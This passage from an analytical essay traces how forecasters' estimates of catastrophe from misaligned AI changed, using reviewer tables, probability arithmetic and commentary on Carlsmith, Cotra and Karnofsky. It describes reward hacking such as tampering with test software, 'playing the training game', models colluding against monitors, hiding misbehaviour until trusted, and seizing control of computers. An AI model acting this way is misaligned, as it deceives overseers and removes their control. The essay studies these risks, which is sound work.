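| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% | Developers may find it easy to train power-seeking away |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% | Society would respond badly to warnings, if any came |
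| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% | The people deploying AI have biases as well as bad incentives |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% | Civilisation would fail even if alignment were not that hard |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% | High-impact failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | almost none | AI may not tend to seek power, and could not keep it for good |
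| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% | Advanced AI is far off, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% | Warnings would lead people to prevent large failures |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% (unclear) | under 0.001% | almost none | May have misread some questions |

Seven of these ten reviewers gave a figure lower than 5%, and the median was 2%. The average, however, was about 16%, because Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, and Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave such high numbers. In his lecture, Carlsmith said that the amount of disagreement disturbed him and that he was "hazily incorporating" it into his view. The reviews could have raised or lowered his estimate, depending on how he averaged them. Kokotajlo may also have influenced him in another way, since Carlsmith's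 essay thanks him for pointing out some of its ideas years before.

The fourth column makes Wallace, a philosopher of physics, look more worried than Carlsmith, though his overall figure is lower. His 2% is low almost entirely because he believes advanced AI probably won't arrive by 2070. If it did, he would think catastrophe more than twice as likely as Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply. So people who agree that the overall risk is low can still disagree completely about what to do when the systems arrive.

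Aschenbrenner (2021) made the fullest published argument for a number below 5% in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He argued that a rogue AI would appear in a world full of other powerful agents, which already keep each other in check. China, for example, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and probably wants power, but it hasn't taken over the world. Other AI systems could fight a rogue one, and governments could cut off its chip supply or bomb its data centres. He thought that disaster required either a sudden explosion in one system's abilities or many systems that all deceived people in the same way for years.

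Carlsmith replied that competition among misaligned systems doesn't protect humans. No single person rules the world, and people constantly hold each other back, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group. He imagined a world of powerful AI systems, each trying to get the most clicks for a different website. None could defeat the others, but humans would still have no say in that world. The systems could also all fail without conspiring, because if nobody has worked out how to align them, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one.

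Carlsmith is more convincing about what competition means. But he admitted that humans might stay competitive for a time using narrower AI tools, cyber-defence and control of computing hardware, which he called a "temporary fix, if it works at all". Aschenbrenner thought it would work for much longer. Neither had much evidence for how long it would work, and this disagreement accounts for much of the difference between 0.5% and 5%.

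The pessimists objected to the structure of the argument as well as the numbers. Soares thought it more natural to multiply the chances of the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, rather than the things that must all go wrong for catastrophe. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose review Carlsmith added in October 2022, made a similar complaint and put the risk at 30%. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this, and the report's appendix also states the argument in terms of survival. But this doesn't answer Soares, because Carlsmith made all the versions agree, and in the survival version humanity is still safe if any one of the six steps fails.

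Others accepted something near 5%. The researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, or 4% after he reconsidered one of them. He thought the difference was tiny compared with their uncertainty. At the end of April 2021, Rob Bensinger pointed out in the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) that Carlsmith was treating the chance of his six-step scenario as roughly the same as the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for the difference.

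### The expected-evidence rule

The 2023 essay draws a general lesson from Carlsmith's mistake about how a forecaster's probabilities can change. Under the expected-evidence rule, a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold it. If that average were higher than her present probability, she would already have a reason to be more worried and should raise her estimate now.

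A rational forecaster can often predict which way her estimate will move. Suppose she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. She will almost certainly move up to 100%. She can't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that she will drop to 0% instead.

Carlsmith's main example concerned GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for a future model. A forecaster might be 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and plan to put the chance of AI doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Her estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

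Now suppose the same forecaster consults her gut while GPT-6 is still far away. She guesses that a scary GPT-6 would leave her at only 20%, so her overall figure is 18%. Then the model comes out, she talks to it, and she is at 50%. She could lose money this way. Before the release she might agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. She thinks the ticket will be worth $20 to her at that point. When the day arrives she values it at $50 and has to hand it over for $30. (Nobody could collect on the bet, but the inconsistency is real.)

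It follows from this rule that a forecaster should never think there is more than a one-in-x chance that her probability will rise x-fold. Suppose her probability is 5% and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will one day reach 10%. Even if it drops to zero in every other case, her expected future probability is 6%, above her current 5%. So she can give a doubling at most a 50% chance, and a tenfold rise at most 10%. Wallace's answers are right at this limit, with a 10% chance that the systems become feasible and a risk ten times higher if they do.

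The corollary restricts very low estimates most. Thorstad, a philosopher who has written sceptically about existential risk, put the probability at one in five million. He should therefore think there is at most a one-in-10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise his estimate above 0.2%. If an impressive new model raised it to 1%, he should have given a model that impressive at most a one-in-50,000 chance beforehand. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk this way makes sense. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should be at least 99% sure that her estimate will never fall to 99%.

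When Carlsmith applied the corollary to himself, he concluded that in 2021 he should have seen less than a 50% chance of doubling his estimate. The doubling alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because events with a chance just under 50% happen often. A rational forecaster at 5% could have reached 10% within a year if she had learned something surprising. The stronger objection is that Carlsmith can't say what surprised him. He allowed that he might have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but he leaned toward a simpler explanation: "I was just wrong." He also doubted that his 2021 self had coherent expectations about his future opinions, which the rule assumes.

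The daily swings in Carlsmith's estimate break the rule more clearly than his revision does. In 2021 his central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on the day, and at Harvard he said that it could reach 40% or more. A reader of the essay calculated that a forecaster who follows the rule has less than a 0.5% chance of making ten complete swings between 20% and 30%. Ten swings between 1% and 10% are far less likely, so Carlsmith can't have been learning something new each time. Grace suggested that a person can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come up on different days. If that is right, each number is a sample of his opinion, and a change from 5% to 10% is well within the range he reported in 2021.

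### An innocent rise and a suspect one

Some forecasters should expect to become more worried even though they think the risk is small. In Grace's example, a passenger on a boat going down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. In a mile she will probably find no sign, and her chance of dying will rise to 10%. It is rational for her to predict this increase now, because there is also a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her risk will drop to zero.

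The arrival of advanced AI is like the waterfall in this example. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but carries a small risk should expect to get more worried as time passes without an AI winter, and to calm down later if things go well. But if the passenger thinks only one waterfall in ten is deadly, learning that there is a waterfall ahead should raise her estimate of the danger to 10% at most. If she sees no sign and still jumps to 50%, either she has learned something surprising about the waterfall or she never believed her one-in-ten figure.

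Carlsmith doesn't apply the test to his own figures, but it can be applied to them. Becoming certain that APS systems would be possible and affordable would have raised his estimate from 5% to about 8%, and also becoming certain of strong incentives to build them would have raised it to about 10%. By March 2022 his estimate was above 10%, though he wasn't certain of either. Evidence that alignment was as hard as his third step supposes would have justified an estimate of about 25%, but he doesn't claim to have found any. His increase was therefore suspect in the essay's sense, and the natural explanation is the one he gives, that the earlier number was too low.

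The river example also assumes that the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is. If she can, and she thinks it is small, she should expect to get calmer as she approaches and hears no roar. Carlsmith suspected that some AI dangers would give warning and that others would look fine until shortly before disaster. He had little patience with pessimists who would accept evidence for worrying more but only theoretical arguments for worrying less, as a person he overheard in 2018 did. Growing calmer doesn't prove safety, either. Another reader gave the example of someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% each year until 2050 and at zero after that. That person will feel a bit safer each year they survive until then.

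### Should he trust the more frightened version of himself?

Under the expected-evidence rule, Carlsmith's 5% estimate was inconsistent with his expectation that he would later be very scared. The rule doesn't determine which of the two to change. He could have kept the 5% and decided that his future fear would be exaggerated. Instead, he made what he called a judgement call to trust the fear, and raised his estimate.

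Carlsmith's main reason was that his future self will know more, because he will have seen the AI systems. He also thought that some things can only be understood up close. For example, he would trust a soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means more than a journalist, even one with an accurate casualty count. He said he would be equally ready to defer to a future self who was less scared.

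The obvious objection is that fear can mislead people when a danger feels close. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane but would be foolish to raise her estimate now because of that. We know her fear is wrong because millions of flights have landed safely. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, so nobody can check fears about them in the same way.

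Carlsmith's essay also gives evidence that his gut responds to vividness. In April 2023 he read a paper about a small simulated town where 25 AI characters invited one another to a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation, although he had long been almost certain that people would build something like this. He blamed his gut for not having seen it coming. But the episode could also show that a cute picture can give him a strong feeling even if he learns nothing new from it. People can also react too little. He points out that when an AI passes a coding interview and you are still sitting in the same flat with the same back pain, it can seem that this can't have been what you were afraid of.

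There is a further problem with his argument. In 2021 and 2022 Carlsmith was only imagining how scared he would be, from the same distance that he thought made his gut unreliable, so his guess contained no information from the future. It was a second opinion of his own about the same question, formed by picturing a particular moment instead of multiplying six numbers. A second estimate is a useful check, but if the two differ, either could be right, or the truth could lie somewhere in between, and trusting the larger one needs a separate reason. Carlsmith had one, because many-step arguments tend to give low totals, and he said in his lecture that this might be affecting his own.

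### What this asks of a moderate optimist

Someone who still holds a figure like 5% can run the same check by asking how high she expects to put the risk when AI systems clearly beat the best humans at science or strategy. Say she gives such systems a 65% chance of arriving. If she expects to put the risk at about 8% then, her 5% is consistent and she can keep it. If she expects to put it at 30%, her overall figure should already be about 20%, which is lower than 30% because the systems might never arrive.

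She should also ask what reassuring evidence she expects to see. If she thinks the risk is low because alignment is tractable, she should expect signs of that, such as steady progress in understanding how models work or an absence of deception in tests. If she expects the news to get worse instead, her present estimate is too low, unless she can explain her expectation as the passenger in the boat can.

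It's much less clear that she should add something extra just because other people's estimates have risen. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% doesn't imply that he will later move to 20%. If 10% is right, his future changes should average zero, and the chance that he ever reaches 20% is at most about one half. He warned against this kind of extrapolation with the example of someone who watches a candidate rise in the polls, becomes 95% sure he will win, and then goes to 100% to avoid another predictable update.

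Past increases are a reason to raise an estimate now only if they reveal a bias that still affects it. If people generally underrate dangers they can't picture, a forecaster who hasn't yet corrected for this should do so now. But one person's revision is weak evidence of how large the correction should be. An economically minded reader of the essay added that repeated revisions in one direction can be rational. Charts of interest-rate forecasts seem to show markets making predictable corrections, and he argued that this can happen when rational people, who could not have seen the pattern in advance, are learning about something that changes slowly.

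Carlsmith was more worried about people who change their estimates too little because they want to look consistent. A sceptic who once said one in five million and now believes 20% might give a lower number to avoid admitting how wrong the old one was. Carlsmith thought the sceptic should just say "oops" and give the number that seems right. The advice is sensible, and Carlsmith had followed it himself, but it doesn't explain how to tell a correction from a change of mood.

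### Carlsmith's view in 2025

On 3 November 2025, days after he left Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining the company that develops the AI model Claude. He was going to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and other companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the whole future of the human species. He gave no date and didn't break the probability into steps, so it can't be compared directly with his 2021 and 2022 estimates. It is consistent with his 2022 estimate of above 10%, but also with a much higher one.

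He did say that he had become more pessimistic, again because of his own thinking. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligent AI safely. In his summary, humanity would have to either get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem. Humanity would be lucky if controlling superintelligent systems turned out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to use weaker AI systems to make very fast progress in a new science. They would have little experience with these systems and would struggle to check the systems' work, and some of the systems might be working against them. They also couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most, and companies and governments would be racing each other throughout.

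In his reply to Aschenbrenner's 2021 review, Carlsmith had called help from early AI systems "one key way I think things could go OK". Four years later it was the main hope in his plan, but working through the details had made him trust it less. He still had a higher opinion of the plan than some of its critics did, but called it "nowhere near good enough". He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to build superintelligence yet. He also said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be. He expected to hold shares in the company, so he had an interest in publishing a lower estimate.

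## Did the Most Important Century series change its view of the risk?

Unlike Cotra and Carlsmith, Karnofsky had no risk estimate to revise, and the first change was in what he wrote about. In *Implications of The Most Important Century* (2022), he announced a second series, because the first had offered little on what people could do to improve the odds. A key focus would be misaligned AI that takes the world away from humans. He thought many readers could imagine people misusing AI but found the idea of AI itself going to war with humanity comical, and he wanted to make it feel serious.

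Karnofsky's claims also became much stronger. In 2021 he left the topic mostly to a guest post by Cotra, which explained why alignment could be hard. A year later, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes, he argued that disaster is likely by default if the methods then in use lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. The later claim is still conditional, though, and he took most of the argument from Cotra.

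### Nearcasting and the missing dates

Karnofsky based the new series on a method he called nearcasting, which meant asking how things would go if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and he thought this was partly because people were guessing at so much else, including what kind of AI would come, how far safety research would have got, and how seriously anyone would take the danger. The assumption that AI arrives early settles most of those questions. He compared nearcasting to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

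This was not a prediction that transformative AI would come soon. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Karnofsky still gave a more than 10% chance of AI that automates science within about 15 years, and thought it more likely than not this century. But that passage repeats his usual summary of the 2021 series. Taken literally, it would mean his estimate had moved from 2036 to 2038, so it is poor evidence of what he believed by then. In the same piece, he added that ten years or less was not out of the question.

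He was just as vague that summer, when he said in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the crucial kind of AI might be thirty years away or only a few. In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reported a reasonable probability of very dangerous capabilities within two years, but he attributed this view to the leadership of Anthropic, where he now works. He does not seem to have published a replacement for his 2021 dates.

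### Cotra's argument for takeover

In July 2022, a month before Cotra published her shorter timeline, her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described the most straightforward route she could imagine, which she called human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains a large neural network on many difficult jobs at once, such as writing software, writing novels, playing games and forecasting. People score the results, and training strengthens whatever the network did to earn a high score. This requires very few new techniques, and OpenAI used a simple version of it for ChatGPT later that year.

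Cotra imagined a company called Magma training a model called Alex in this way. She assumed that Magma is racing to build the most capable model it can, that the method can produce a model that automates scientific research, and that Magma's safety work is naive. Naive here means that Magma trains Alex to behave well wherever people can check, and trusts that this is enough.

Such broad training would teach Alex a lot about the world, including how Magma trains its models and what the people scoring them like or overlook. Usually the best way to get a high score is to do the job honestly, but the scorers make mistakes. Suppose Alex writes a program and also tampers with the testing software to make the program look better than it is. If nobody notices, the score goes up and training makes Alex more likely to tamper again. Over many tasks, a model that does whatever earns the best score will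 score slightly higher than an honest one. Cotra called this "playing the training game", and almost all the time it looks like good behaviour from the outside.

Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and they make discoveries faster than people can follow. Until now Alex has behaved well because humans controlled its scores, and they are losing that control. If Alex's goal is high scores, it can get them more reliably by seizing the computers that record them and keeping people from interfering. If training has left it with some other goal, taking control still helps, for the reasons Carlsmith gave in 2021.

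There might be warnings before this happened, but Cotra thought that if Magma penalised Alex for each one, this would mostly teach Alex to be patient, much as Carlsmith had feared. In his January 2023 piece, Karnofsky imagined two employees of an AI company arguing over a chart, which shows the company finding fewer bad incidents as its models become more powerful. One employee extends the line and concludes that a big enough model will be perfectly safe, while the other thinks the models are learning not to get caught.

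Cotra concluded that takeover is likely if all three of her assumptions hold. She did not claim that they will, so her argument gives no overall probability of takeover. It also doesn't settle whether the missing countermeasures would be easy or nearly impossible. Someone could accept her argument and still be fairly optimistic if they expected companies to do more than train away visible misbehaviour.

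One reader questioned the assumption about the method, because surveys suggested that most machine learning researchers did not expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years, so they presumably doubted that this method would be enough to build it. Cotra already thought that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely it was that its developers had used roughly this method, since they would have had less time to invent another. The argument is therefore most worrying for people who expect transformative AI soon.

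I would expect a sceptic to push hardest on the scoring mistakes.

A model that tampers without being caught might learn a general policy of doing whatever its scorers rate highly, or it might learn only to tamper with testing software. Cotra's conclusion depends on the model learning the general policy, and in 2022 she had little experimental evidence that training would produce it.

### Between 10% and 90%

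Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, asked what Magma, Cotra's imaginary company, could do. In his version, Magma has between six months and two years before a competitor is likely to deploy something similar. Magma may cause the catastrophe itself if it uses its systems, but somebody less careful may cause it if Magma holds back. He thought Magma should therefore try to build systems safe enough to help with the wider problem, by doing alignment research, strengthening computer security, or helping governments agree on rules and enforce them.

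He went through a long list of measures and found drawbacks in all of them. Magma could spend a hundred times the usual effort looking for problems in code that had passed its normal checks. It could search for situations in which a model thinks it has a real chance to escape, and train it not to try. It could also have AI systems monitor one another, which he considered central to the approach. A model that resembles the one it is monitoring might notice an opportunity for deception that no human would see. But when two models disagree, a human still has to decide which one is lying. The models might also agree that one will keep quiet now and the other will reward it once they are in charge.

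Karnofsky thought that if models rarely learn to play the training game, companies can fix bad behaviour as it turns up, and the outlook is good almost regardless of anything else. If AI jumps quickly from well below its supervisors' abilities to well above them, he expected none of his measures to work. He thought the truth probably lay in between, where much would depend on whether AI systems can keep each other honest and on how careful the company is.

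He concluded that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in this scenario, where transformative AI is about a year away, "under 10% or over 90%". This appears to be the first figure he published for the risk of misalignment, so it can't be called a revision. It is also conditional on that scenario, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

It is better to compare Karnofsky's range with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk once the systems are feasible and people want to build them. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers put that risk at just under 10%, about Karnofsky's lower limit. Six of the ten reviewers in the table above gave answers that imply a conditional risk below 10%, and one gave an answer above 90%, so Karnofsky's range, though wide, leaves out seven of the ten. But the reviewers were considering AI that might arrive at any time in the next fifty years,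 and some would surely have given a higher figure for AI arriving next year.

### Success without dignity

In March 2023 Karnofsky published a post called "Success without dignity". The title is a reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was doomed and should at least die with dignity by putting up a good fight. Karnofsky thought this conflated how well people handle AI with whether they survive it. Even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, he saw a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover. That is a weak claim, equivalent to the 90% upper limit on the risk from the year before. He was arguing against people who were nearly certain of doom, and he wrote that his point was nothing like "We will be fine".

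The post is about AI roughly as capable as a person. Karnofsky thought aligning such systems might be easy, or even no problem at all, but might also be extremely hard. Much depends on how often scorers make mistakes that reward deception. It also matters whether people approve each step of a model's work or only the final result of a long task, which leaves more room to cheat. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably has the concept of doing what someone wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it aim for that. Fooling a competent auditor could be too difficult to be worth learning for a system that is only human-level.

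Karnofsky was also unsure whether a capable system has to be ambitious. Nate Soares had argued to him at length that it does. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident of that view after a lot more thinking, but he did not accept it as the default. The best models of early 2023 had learned almost entirely by predicting text, with very little trial and error. He found that encouraging but guessed that the situation would get worse.

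If alignment at this level turned out to be manageable, ordinary effort could deal with much of the remaining risk. Companies have commercial reasons to test their models hard, if only to avoid lawsuits. Safe systems would eventually outnumber dangerous ones, and companies could use the safe ones for work on alignment, security and evidence about the risks. This research would not have to keep pace with AI development for long, because one cheap general solution, or one decisive demonstration of danger, might change everybody's behaviour. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris that July, Karnofsky admitted that in some ways he hated this idea, because it was lazy and left the problem until the world was already in chaos. But he thought a few months might be enough for AI systems to do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research.

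He also appealed to history. The campaign against smallpox, the subsidies that made solar power cheap, and whatever has prevented nuclear war since 1945 probably all looked messy to the people involved. A bednet with large holes can still keep someone from getting malaria. But these are all cases that went well, and we can't examine the civilisations that ended badly. His stronger point is that takeover is a specific event, so people who are sure it will happen should have to explain why. This is an argument against near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

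Karnofsky named three objections to his picture. AI might race past human level before anyone could use human-level systems, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions with it, or a few misaligned systems might be able to do fatal damage even when safe ones greatly outnumber them. He called all three plausible and put each below 50%, but any one of them would badly damage the picture. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that none of them held would be only about 22%. The objections probably overlap, which would raise that number, and catastrophe would not be certain even if one were true. Still, the good outcome has to get past all three objections, whereas in Carlsmith's six-step argument it is catastrophe that has to get past every step.

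### Less dignity, more hope

By 2025 Karnofsky thought the world was handling AI about as badly as he had once supposed for the sake of argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he rated humanity's performance "pretty close to a 0" on a scale from 0 to 10. He was happy for people to rush ahead with almost any other technology and deal with problems as they came up, but he thought AI was different because it would be the second species ever able to transform the world, and companies were racing to build it for money.

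This was worse than he had expected in 2023. That year the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had spoken out about the danger, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and Britain had hosted an international summit. Since then, he said, opponents had crushed quite moderate attempts at regulation, and some politicians had tried to block American states from regulating AI without offering federal rules in return. About six months before the interview, he had described the change in a private document titled "Less Dignity, More Hope".

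Karnofsky drew hope from how the technology had developed. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the dangers of superintelligence famous, used to show a chart that placed a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, suggesting that AI would pass both at nearly the same time. Karnofsky considered the chart refuted. He thought AI had passed the village idiot around the release of GPT-4, and two and a half years later researchers were still studying systems capable enough to be interesting but not to take over.

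He had also expected companies to train AI on open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible over a long period, which would reward it for gathering power. Instead, they had got surprisingly far by training it on short tasks with easily checked results, especially in programming. A model trained this way may learn to fake a test result, but it gets little practice at accumulating resources. He thought a faster route to advanced AI might be safer in this one respect, because long open-ended training would have less time to become normal. He was not confident that any of this would last.

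Karnofsky also separated misaligned AI from AI that is both misaligned and power-seeking, a distinction he took from Carlsmith. Today's models are plainly misaligned, he said, since they cheat on programming tasks and companies can't fully control how they behave. But people had looked hard for models that try to gather resources for themselves and had found very little. Most humans have some bad values too, and still do useful work and obey the law. He spoke before the incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were a matter of misconfiguration and not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

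The lack of visible power-seeking offers limited comfort. In the same interview, Karnofsky said that the best strategy for an AI that wants to take over might be to do nothing suspicious, because if it is helpful and honest for long enough, people will put it in charge of everything anyway. He didn't think the models of 2025 were covering their tracks, because they were too unreliable to manage it. That seems right for those models, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

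Karnofsky's overall judgement was that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the transcript gives his odds as roughly 50/50, which is less optimistic than "probably", and he called it a subjective guess. Both are well within the range he gave in 2022. He may have become more hopeful, or only more specific. Unlike Cotra and Carlsmith, he did not announce that he had become more worried about misalignment.

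Much of Karnofsky's confidence rested on the idea that if responsible companies' AI systems had most of the world's resources, they would contain the others, as the police generally contain criminals who follow fewer rules. Robert Wiblin, the host, replied that this could fail if the most reckless company had the best model, if one company pulled far ahead very quickly, or if defenders could not stop an engineered pandemic. Karnofsky agreed that these things could happen but did not see why anyone should expect them.

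Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has been less relaxed about relying on AI to make AI safe. In October 2025, she discussed with Wiblin how the leading companies all plan to do this, though none has committed to putting a particular share of its AI labour into safety when the time comes. In the episode's summary of her view, people would be "white-knuckling it the whole way through" even if the plan succeeded.

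### His employer and its interest

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. When Wiblin raised this in the 2025 interview, he put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. It has since grown much larger. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of the company, which would be worth almost $7 billion at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them more than a billion dollars. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing.

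Karnofsky answered that the concern was completely legitimate and that people shouldn't trust him. He said he had never cared much about money, but didn't expect anyone to believe that either. A company that sells advanced AI benefits if people think the danger is serious enough to need careful companies but manageable enough to keep building. Karnofsky's own view of the danger is close to that. His financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, and it predates his job. He disclosed his marriage in 2023, the year he wrote "Success without dignity", so none of his more hopeful statements date from a time when he was clearly independent.

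Karnofsky's work at Anthropic gave the question practical consequences. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

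In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think the catastrophic risk from AI systems at the time was high, and that this risk had not prompted the rewrite. He did not think any voluntary policy could keep the risks low, and had already told Wiblin that only government rules could. But he saw no sense in one company stopping while the others continued, because he believes many of them don't want to slow down at all.

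He also admitted a mistake about visible warnings. When he helped design such policies in 2023, he assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous, in time for companies to call for action. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected companies to spend a long time unable either to show that their systems are safe or to convince anyone else that they are dangerous.

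## Could shorter timelines alone push the risk above ten percent?

Cotra shortened her timelines and Carlsmith raised his risk estimate in the same year, but the first change may not fully explain the second. An estimate like Carlsmith's multiplies two probabilities. One is the chance that somebody can build the dangerous systems by a certain date, and the other is the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe once they can. A shorter timeline directly raises only the chance that the systems can be built by that date.

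Shorter timelines alone can't take the risk above 10% if the other 2021 credences in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* stay fixed. The paper gives a 65% chance that the relevant systems will be possible by 2070. Its other five credences multiply to 7.9% (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), and 65% of 7.9% is Carlsmith's 5.1%. Certainty that the systems will be possible by 2070 would therefore raise the total only to 7.9%. Adding certainty about the incentives to build them would raise it to 9.9%.

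Carlsmith also allows for catastrophes that skip a step in his argument, which adds a percentage point or two and brings his total to 6% or 7%. Scaling that total up as if the AI were certain to arrive gives between 9% and 11%. So shorter timelines alone could push a forecaster's estimate slightly above ten percent, but only if she had no doubt left about arrival.

Cotra's revision was much smaller than that. In 2020 she gave transformative AI a little over 65% by 2070. In 2022 she gave it 60% by 2050, and expected the probability to rise very slowly toward 75% after that if her reasons for expecting it soon turned out to be wrong. Even a generous 80% by 2070 raises Carlsmith's total to only 6.3%, so moving the median ten years earlier adds about one percentage point.

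The effect is small because Carlsmith's estimate depends on whether the systems arrive by 2070, regardless of when. Moving an arrival from 2050 to 2040, as Cotra did with her median, therefore adds nothing to the total. The effect is larger with a nearer end date. If transformative AI stands in for APS systems, Cotra's revised probability for 2036 raises the risk of catastrophe by that year from 1.2% to 2.8%. Someone thinking about the next fifteen years had good reason to become more than twice as worried in 2022, although much of the increase was the same danger coming sooner.

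### What it takes to reach ten percent

A forecaster who keeps Carlsmith's 65% for timelines needs a conditional risk of about 15.4% to reach 10% overall, nearly double his 7.9%. For most of the other steps, even certainty about that step alone isn't enough. Certainty about incentives raises the overall risk to 6.4%, certainty that the failures will do a trillion dollars of damage raises it to 7.9%, and certainty that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe raises it to 5.4%.

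Only the two steps at 40% could rise enough to push the risk above ten percent. One is that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and the other is that the damage grows until humanity loses control. The table shows how far these probabilities would have to rise, alone or together.

| Chance of APS systems by 2070 | Conditional risk needed for 10% overall | One credence rises to | Or both rise to |
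|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15.4% | 78% | 56% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 56% | 47% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 51% | 45% |

The last column matters most for a moderate optimist. With an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives, moving from 40% to 50% on two hard questions is enough to bring the risk to about ten percent. That is an ordinary change of mind, and she could make it without noticing that she had given up anything important.

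### Early arrivals and the average

Shorter timelines can raise the risk estimate indirectly. Carlsmith's five later credences are averages over all the years in which the systems might arrive, a span of fifty years in 2021. If early arrival is more dangerous, moving probability toward the early years raises those averages, even when the forecaster's estimate of the danger in each year stays the same.

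Cotra's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect is. The conditional risks in the table are invented, and they make early arrival more than twice as dangerous as late arrival. Combined with Cotra's old dates, they reproduce Carlsmith's 5%.

| When the systems arrive | Cotra's probability, 2020 | Cotra's probability, 2022 | Invented conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% | 12% |
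| 2037 to 2050 | 35% | 25% | 7% |
| 2051 to 2070 | 15% | 20% (extrapolated) | 5% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 7% | |

Even then, the total risk reaches only 7%. For her new dates alone to raise it to 10%, the risk would have to be about 25% if AI arrives by 2036 and less than 3% if it arrives later. Hardly anyone believes that early AI would be nine times as dangerous as late AI.

One forecaster who put the overall risk at about 50% has also published estimates by arrival date: 60% if AI of roughly human ability arrives between 2025 and 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for the two decades after that, and 45% for anything later. The odds for the earliest period are about 1.8 times those for the latest, so the risk falls noticeably with later dates, but less steeply than in the invented figures above. These estimates are also guesses, and they show only that someone can be very worried about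 AI without thinking that the date decides the outcome.

Asking the question this way can also mislead, because supposing that the systems arrive in 2042 is different from adopting the views of someone who expects them in 2042. That person probably also has beliefs about how difficult AI is to build, and those beliefs may lower her risk estimate more than the extra years do.

### Why early AI might be more dangerous

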